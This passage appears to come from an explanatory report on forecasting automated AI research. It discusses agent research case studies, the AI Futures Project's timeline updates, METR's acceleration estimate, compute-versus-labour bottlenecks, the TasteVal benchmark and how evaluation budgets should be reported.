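Open-ended research is even harder to score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the two case studies, argues that most benchmarks cover only narrow tasks with easily verified results. Two cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they show that an agent can complete every checkable step and still produce research that experts don't accept.

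The agents' research judgement may be improving, though. In interviews for OpenAI's November report, researchers criticized that judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed. But they said OpenAI's Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

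The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026, progress seemed slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later revised that figure to 75%.

In November the group shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even the member with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also sees a 35% to 65%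 chance that, before 2028, AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks.

The main reason was a METR estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, AI raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times normal, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

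METR's estimate does not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also relies on benchmarks with clearly defined tasks. Scores on these benchmarks can rise because models improve or because evaluators allow them more computation, and progress may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

The bottleneck formula gives another reason for caution. If 70% of research is checkable, making that part 2.4 times as fast speeds up research as a whole 1.7-fold. But the overall speed-up can't exceed 3.3-fold until AI also takes over some of the remaining 30%. A 1.7-fold speed-up is therefore weak evidence that a tenfold one will follow.

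The group's earlier method raises the same issue. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) favoured extrapolating how much AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how long the speed-up minus one takes to double, so a twofold speed-up becomes threefold, then fivefold, then ninefold. This growth can continue only if the share of work that AI can do keeps rising or researchers keep rearranging their work around it.

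The skill model allows such a rise, because a better AI model can take over tasks that have no verifier. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends heavily on how fast research judgement improves, and there is much less evidence about that than about coding.

### Compute as the bottleneck

Even perfect automated researchers would have to wait for experiments. In its September report, OpenAI calls compute a limiting factor that may become more important as others diminish. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown considerably, so coding agents can't explain the whole increase.

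OpenAI's researchers seem to value compute and colleagues about equally. Asked what they would sacrifice to keep their coding agents, the typical researcher was willing to lose 40% of the people on the team or 30% of its compute. The question was hypothetical, and the answers are a better guide to small changes in today's mix of compute and staff than to a future with vast numbers of AI researchers.

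Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI consider such a future. Ho and Whitfill ask how much AI progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. The answer depends on how easily research labour can replace compute. A common economic formula is

output = (½·C^r + ½·L^r)^(1/r),

where C is compute, L is labour, and r says how well one replaces the other. Suppose labour rises a millionfold while compute stays the same. If r is −1, output only doubles. If r is 0.5, it rises about 250,000-fold. Both values seem reasonable when the two inputs change by a few per cent, so small errors in r lead to enormous differences in the forecast. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve them.

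People who doubt the bottleneck reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures this directly. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments, which separates judgement from programming skill. Each run is limited to 40 H100-hours of compute and 120 hours of elapsed time. A model that matches the best human expert's score with half the experimental compute gets a multiplier of 2.

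Sherburn tested 20 models on eight research problems, with at least two human experts per problem. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that $1 million of its experiments would achieve as much as $2.3 million of the expert's. If each experiment costs $10,000, the chance of success per experiment (p) needed for a 95% chance of at least one success on a $1 million budget would fall from 3% to 1.3%.

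Frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores show no such acceleration. This is possible because when scores rise slowly with compute, a slightly better score can take much more compute to reach. A forecast based on the multiplier will therefore show much faster progress than one based on the score, even though both describe the same runs.

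TasteVal gives every model its research problem, so it does not test how well models choose problems. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, found that strong language models propose a narrower range of ideas than people do. This would limit a large search even if each idea were reasonable, because many attempts would overlap. TasteVal's experiments are also small, and a model that saves compute within 40 GPU-hours may be worse at predicting what happens in a training run that takes thousands of GPU-hours.

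Judgement can't remove the bottleneck altogether. If 3% of experiments succeed, a laboratory needs to run 33 on average to get one success. Choosing perfectly would reduce this to one, but the laboratory would still have to run that experiment. Further gains would have to come from experiments that need less compute, or from more compute.

### Reporting budgets

Evaluators can keep forecasters from mistaking higher spending for greater model skill by testing old and new models with the same budgets. The table shows hypothetical success rates for two models.

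| | $1 per task | $100 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 20% | 35% |
| This year's model | 38% | 50% |

If a developer publishes only last year's result at $1 per task and this year's at $100, the success rate appears to rise by 30 percentage points. When both models have the same budget, the new one scores 18 points higher at $1 and 15 points higher at $100. A forecaster who expects another 30 points next year assumes that spending will rise another hundredfold, to $10,000 per task.

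The effect of a larger budget also varies between models, so correcting every score by the same amount would not work. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were among the models that scored better with larger compute and data budgets on FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs. Success rates at several budgets are much more useful than a single score.

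A report on a research agent should list the tokens used by the model separately from the GPU-hours used by its experiments, because the two have different prices and may limit progress at different times. The report should also give the number of attempts and verifier calls, the hours of human help, and the cost of failures as well as successes. If it gives costs in dollars, it should state the prices used, since Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures appeared to cost about half as much before OpenAI published its prices.

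Someone may later want to compare a new model with an old one at a budget that nobody tried at the time. Developers often withdraw old models, so evaluators should test each model while it is still available, using much larger budgets than users normally pay for.
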